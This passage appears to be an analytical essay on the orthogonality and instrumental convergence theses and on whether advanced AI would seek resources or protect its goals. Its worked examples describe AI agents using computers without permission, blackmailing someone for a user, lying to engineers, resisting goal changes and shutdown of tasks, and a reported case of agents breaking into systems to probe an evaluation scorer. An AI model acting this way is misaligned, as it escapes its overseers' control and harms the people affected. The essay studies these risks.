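Variance alone can't tell us whether a system has a goal. Suppose the courier who compares times is often distracted and takes the bridge on only seven mornings in ten. A colleague who doesn't care about arriving soon takes it equally often, but chooses by tossing a lopsided coin. If we count the bridge as 1 and the road as 0, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each. After the council widens the road, the first courier, as distracted as ever, takes the bridge on three mornings in ten, while her colleague still takes it on seven. The variance is still 0.21 for both, but the first courier's average has fallen from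 0.7 to 0.3, as we would expect given her goal.

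## What the dispute changes in predictions about advanced AI

Anyone who knew the distracted courier's goal could have predicted that she would take the road more often once the council had widened it. People who forecast the behavior of advanced AI often reason the same way, but they don't know what the machine's goal will be. Bostrom claimed in 2012 that we can infer little about a machine's final goal from its intelligence, and that we can predict a good deal about what it will do without knowing that goal.

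### What the two claims assume

According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, an agent of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals, so a highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis is about what is possible, not how easy it would be to give an agent a particular goal. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as a superintelligent agent whose final goal is to be stupid.

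*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment, while in the weak version each such pair is possible in *some* environment.

Both versions assume that we can separate what an agent wants from what it knows and can do, as expected utility theory separates utilities from probabilities. They don't assume that the agent has only one goal or that anyone could write its goals down. *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower version in three steps. First, superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. Second, if people can build an AI as intelligent as a human, they can build it with a very wide range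 of goals. Third, if that is true, any superintelligent agent that people could build, directly or indirectly, could also have a very wide range of goals.

Bostrom's second claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. The usual examples are surviving and acquiring resources. Miller and colleagues compare this to guessing that a stranger values health and wealth without knowing what she would do with them.

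The claim that agents with almost any final goal will seek resources assumes that the agent acts for the sake of its goal, that extra resources help with that goal, and that nothing else the agent cares about outweighs the help. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If an act promotes a goal whenever it makes success more likely, getting almost any extra resource will promote almost any goal, but often by very little.

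Suppose a courier firm leaves a program running overnight to plan the next day's rounds. The program has a 95% chance of finishing by six on its own computer, and a 99% chance if it also uses a second computer without permission. We can give finishing by six a utility of 1 and not finishing 0. If the program's utility function counts nothing else, using the second computer gains 0.04, so the program uses it. If the function also subtracts 0.1 for acting without permission, the program leaves the second computer alone. But on a busy night the chances might be 40% and 90%. The gain is then 0.5, which is more than the 0.1 penalty, so the program uses the second computer. The goal of finishing always gives the program some reason to do this, but we can't predict whether it will unless we know what else it values and how hard the task is.

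### Heylighen's case against one overriding goal

In a paper of August 2026, Heylighen rejects both of Bostrom's claims. He starts with living things, which must maintain themselves or die. An animal is more likely to survive if some internal mechanism rejects bad options before they kill it. Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous.

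Selectors respond to particular circumstances, and Heylighen thinks that nothing in the animal combines their results into a single score. A hungry person eats without restraint, but when he is less hungry he remembers that he wants to lose weight. Heylighen sees this inconsistency as an advantage. An animal may approach something interesting until it hears a twig crack, and then its suppressed fear takes over.

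The selectors also direct an animal's attention to what matters, and Heylighen thinks this is how living things avoid the frame problem. He thinks machines face the same problem. His example is a 500-word answer written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers, and no computer could calculate a utility for each.

Language models avoid this search by choosing a plausible continuation of the text so far. They learned what is plausible from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorbed the writers' values along with their knowledge. He thinks a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production will never propose human flesh as a raw material, however intelligent it is, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible continuation.

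He concludes that one overriding goal cannot govern a flexible intelligence. A model that judged every step only by the number of paperclips would lose its learned sense of relevance and face the impossible search again. Broad instrumental goals would make the search even harder. A machine that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider countless things, including rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would also have to check whether its remedies conflict, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites increases the risk of rust.

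This argument rules out a machine that finds the best possible plan, but not one that finds good plans. Heylighen estimates that a game of chess has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves. Chess programs examine a tiny fraction of them and still beat the best human players. They need to select which moves to examine, but the selection serves the goal of winning. Similarly, a machine could use what it had learned from human writing to generate options, and use a separate goal to choose among them. Heylighen objects that the shortcuts that work in chess don't obviously work elsewhere. That is true, but on his own account language models have acquired a sense of relevance that works across many subjects.

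A machine can also have a reason to seek resources without knowing every obstacle it will face. People save money for emergencies without knowing what those emergencies will be. Money, electricity and computing power are useful partly because they help with unforeseen problems.

Heylighen also argues that AI systems get their goals from their users and, because they have not evolved to survive and compete, lack the drives that make people seek power. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious because humans are. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such drives, since the paperclip machine would preserve itself only as a means of making paperclips.

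If users supply the goals, that even lends some support to a modest form of orthogonality. Heylighen warns that criminals and terrorists will ask models for help, and he wants developers to train models to refuse. Models need this training because the abilities that make them useful to honest users would also make them useful to criminals.

Heylighen further concedes that a model trying to help a user who is about to lose his job might look for evidence to blackmail the user's boss. He expects training to prevent obvious cases like this, but the example shows how an ordinary request can give a model a reason to seek power over someone. He also thinks that AI agents able to copy themselves independently could evolve their own values and compete with people for electricity.

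### Grietzer's case for practices

Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) goes further than Heylighen, arguing that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. He says rational people fit their actions to *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice includes actions, habits, standards for judging actions, and resources. When it flourishes, work that is good by its standards makes further good work possible.

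Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao describes many merits in mathematics, such as elegance and rigour, and adds that the best work is part of a larger story and leads to more good work of many kinds. Grietzer thinks it is mostly unnatural to distinguish between valuing an elegant proof for its own sake and valuing it as a means to later proofs. In his view, the mathematician is trying to promote mathematics mathematically, and he generalizes this to the formula "promote *x* *x*-ingly".

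The formula restricts the means an agent will use. Someone who only wanted to spread as many scientific truths as possible might resort to propaganda, bribery or fraud, but a person committed to science tries to spread what she thinks is true by doing good research.

Grietzer proposes a decision rule for virtues such as honesty. The agent assigns one utility to the honesty of an act and another to the honesty it expects of its own later acts, then adds the two. Both utilities have upper limits, and the second limit is lower. For example, the limits might be 10 and 3.

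| Act | Honesty now | Later honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a full answer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Leave out a detail in order to finish a public log of its work | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Lie to stop engineers from making it less honest | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent accepts a small loss of honesty now for a large gain later, but it won't tell the lie, because under Grietzer's rule later honesty can never add more than 3. An agent that maximized its lifetime honesty might tell it, since enough honest years could outweigh one lie.

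As the table suggests, Grietzer acknowledges that we could describe his agents as maximizing expected utility, although their utility functions would look unnatural because they involve complicated relations between acts and outcomes. But unlike the function Shah constructed for the twitching robot, the rule these agents follow is short and gives the testable prediction that they will refuse to lie, even to promote honesty.

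It is less clear what limits a practice would place on the things an agent does to support it. To support her work, a mathematician picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. A machine devoted to mathematics would search for papers, and Grietzer asks whether it would also harvest the Earth for computing power. He thinks mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude this, though he calls the prospects "good, but not simple". Practices depend on other practices that maintain them and supply resources, and these may need limits too. In his example, an AI marriage therapist on Mars looks after one couple appropriately but harvests the Earth to become a better therapist for them.

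Grietzer's solution is for agents to carry out every practice kindly, honestly and respectfully. This may be a good way to design them, but then kindness and respect, more than devotion to mathematics, would keep an agent from seizing resources. Practicing mathematics would, by itself, still give it a reason to acquire more computing power, just as a goal would. Grietzer suggests conditions under which developers could train such agents, but he reports no experiment showing that the training would work.

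### Approximate and temporary goals

Heylighen and Grietzer may be right that no intelligent agent would let a single goal govern everything it does. Much of the danger that Bostrom describes could remain, because an agent with many values may find that the same resources serve most of them. Conflict between its values would weaken its pursuit of resources only if some of those values counted against pursuing them. AI Impacts gives the example of a company that keeps replacing its chief executive. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its main business. This wastes a lot of effort, and the pressure towards consistency that Grace describes would favour a change. But if every chief executive wants more cash, the company will keep raising it.

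An agent may also pursue a goal erratically, as a model with high error-incoherence might. Erratic behaviour gives good protection against harms that require a long plan, unless the agent can notice and correct its mistakes, but little protection against a harm that takes a single act. Suppose the overnight program takes the second computer on one night in ten, at random. The chance that it does so at least once in thirty nights is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If a harmful plan instead requires thirty correct steps in a row, and the program gets each step right nine times in ten, the plan will work with a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

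The program's goal lasts only until six in the morning, but during the night its reason to use the second computer is as strong as if its goal were to plan rounds forever, because the computer would help with tonight's work. It has no reason to gather resources for later, since a computer that arrived next week would be of no use to it. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that had broken into outside systems during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Investigators inferred this motive afterwards.

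A short-term goal therefore gives some protection against an agent that accumulates power over years, but much less against one that takes too much power in order to finish today's task, especially if the task is difficult.

### Whether an agent would protect its goal

Long-range predictions also depend on whether an agent keeps the goal it starts with. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

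Miller and colleagues explain the reasoning with a machine that makes paperclips and is considering whether to care about thumbtacks instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and since it hasn't changed yet, it judges each by how many paperclips would result from adopting it. It will therefore probably keep its present goal.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might prefer its utility function to have a particular form, or storing the function might use too many resources. An agent might also gain by changing its function where others can see. For example, its enemies might not attack if they knew it had come to value revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it much worse off.

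Miller and colleagues develop this last exception. In one of their examples, a machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Suppose good treatment adds 10 to the machine's utility and giving the reward subtracts 4. Once Alice has treated it well, the machine does better by keeping the reward. She foresees this and treats it badly, so it gets 0. Now suppose the machine changes its utility function so that breaking a promise subtracts 6, and lets Alice see the change. It will then prefer to give the reward, so she treats it well. By its *old* function the machine now gets 10 − 4 = 6 instead of 0, so that function gives it a reason to make the change.

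A machine is likely to make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. Miller and colleagues therefore expect different results in different environments.

| The machine's environment | Expected change to its utility function |
|---|---|
| It is by far the most powerful agent | None for this reason |
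| A few other agents are powerful enough to matter | Some modification |
| Many equally capable machines compete to survive | Almost all of the original function disappears |

Miller and colleagues count these cases against the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, because a machine's intelligence affects which changes it makes to its goals. They don't count them against the weak version, since a machine with no powerful rivals could keep almost any goal.

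A series of sensible changes can also end badly by the standard of the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer allies with a thumbtack maximizer, and each changes its utility function to value both products equally. They later meet a stronger machine that values thumbtacks and wants to eliminate paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values, and they agree because peace will allow so many more thumbtacks. Each change was an improvement according to the function the machine had at the time, but the former paperclip maximizer now wants to eliminate paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first new function resist any later change that was worse according to the original one. But an ally may trust the machine less if such protections make it easier for the machine to drop the ally's goal.

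In these cases the original goal helps cause the change and lets an observer predict it, but it becomes a poor guide to what the machine does afterwards. To forecast further ahead, the observer must also know which other agents the machine will meet and what those agents can see of its goals.

### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject Omohundro's argument even for an agent with nobody to bargain with. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). They argue that an agent does not violate means-rationality by dropping a goal.

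In an online discussion of the paper by Southan and colleagues, a critic simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it. According to Southan and colleagues, she therefore never fails to take the required means to a goal she has at the time.

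The critic answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants to paint the wall and knows she has to keep that goal to finish. Southan and colleagues reply that keeping the goal is a special kind of means, because if she drops it, she never fails at something that is still her goal. The critic responds that the irrationality lies in not taking a necessary means, no matter when the failure comes.

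The critic seems to be right if Marian wants the wall to *be* blue on the first day. Suppose she also throws away her paint that evening. This is clearly irrational if she will still have the goal in the morning. On Southan and colleagues' view, it seems to become acceptable if she will have lost the goal by then, yet in both cases she is preventing something she now wants. Their view is more plausible if she only intends to paint the wall and has no wish about how it will look after she drops that intention. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and he thinks a machine's goals could lack features of human goals. Another participant objected that a goal without any desire to achieve it is hardly a goal.

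Participants also distinguished several ways an agent might evaluate its future. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days. After the first day, it could switch to a goal so easy that it would score 1,000 a day on that goal, but it would make no more paperclips.

| How the machine scores its future | Keep the goal | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten days by its present goal | 100 | 10 | Keep |
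| Each day by the goal it has that day | 100 | 10 + 9 × 1,000 = 9,010 | Switch |
| Only the first day, by its present goal | 10 | 10 | Either |

Omohundro's argument works for the machine in the first row. One participant expected people to build machines of that kind, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes future machines will resemble the agents we know, while the instrumental convergence thesis was meant to cover any likely superintelligence. He also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that machines will abandon their goals. So even if his argument about Marian fails, a forecaster who knows that a machine has a goal still needs evidence about how it evaluates its future before inferring that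 it will protect that goal. How it evaluates its future will depend on how people build and train it.

He must also know exactly what the goal is. Suppose the courier firm's manager cancels the planning job and asks the program to write invoices instead. The program has a reason to resist if its final goal is to finish the rounds by six, but a reason to start on the invoices if its final goal is to do whatever the manager currently asks. It might resist an engineer who tried to change either goal, but it would resist the manager's new instruction only if it had the first.
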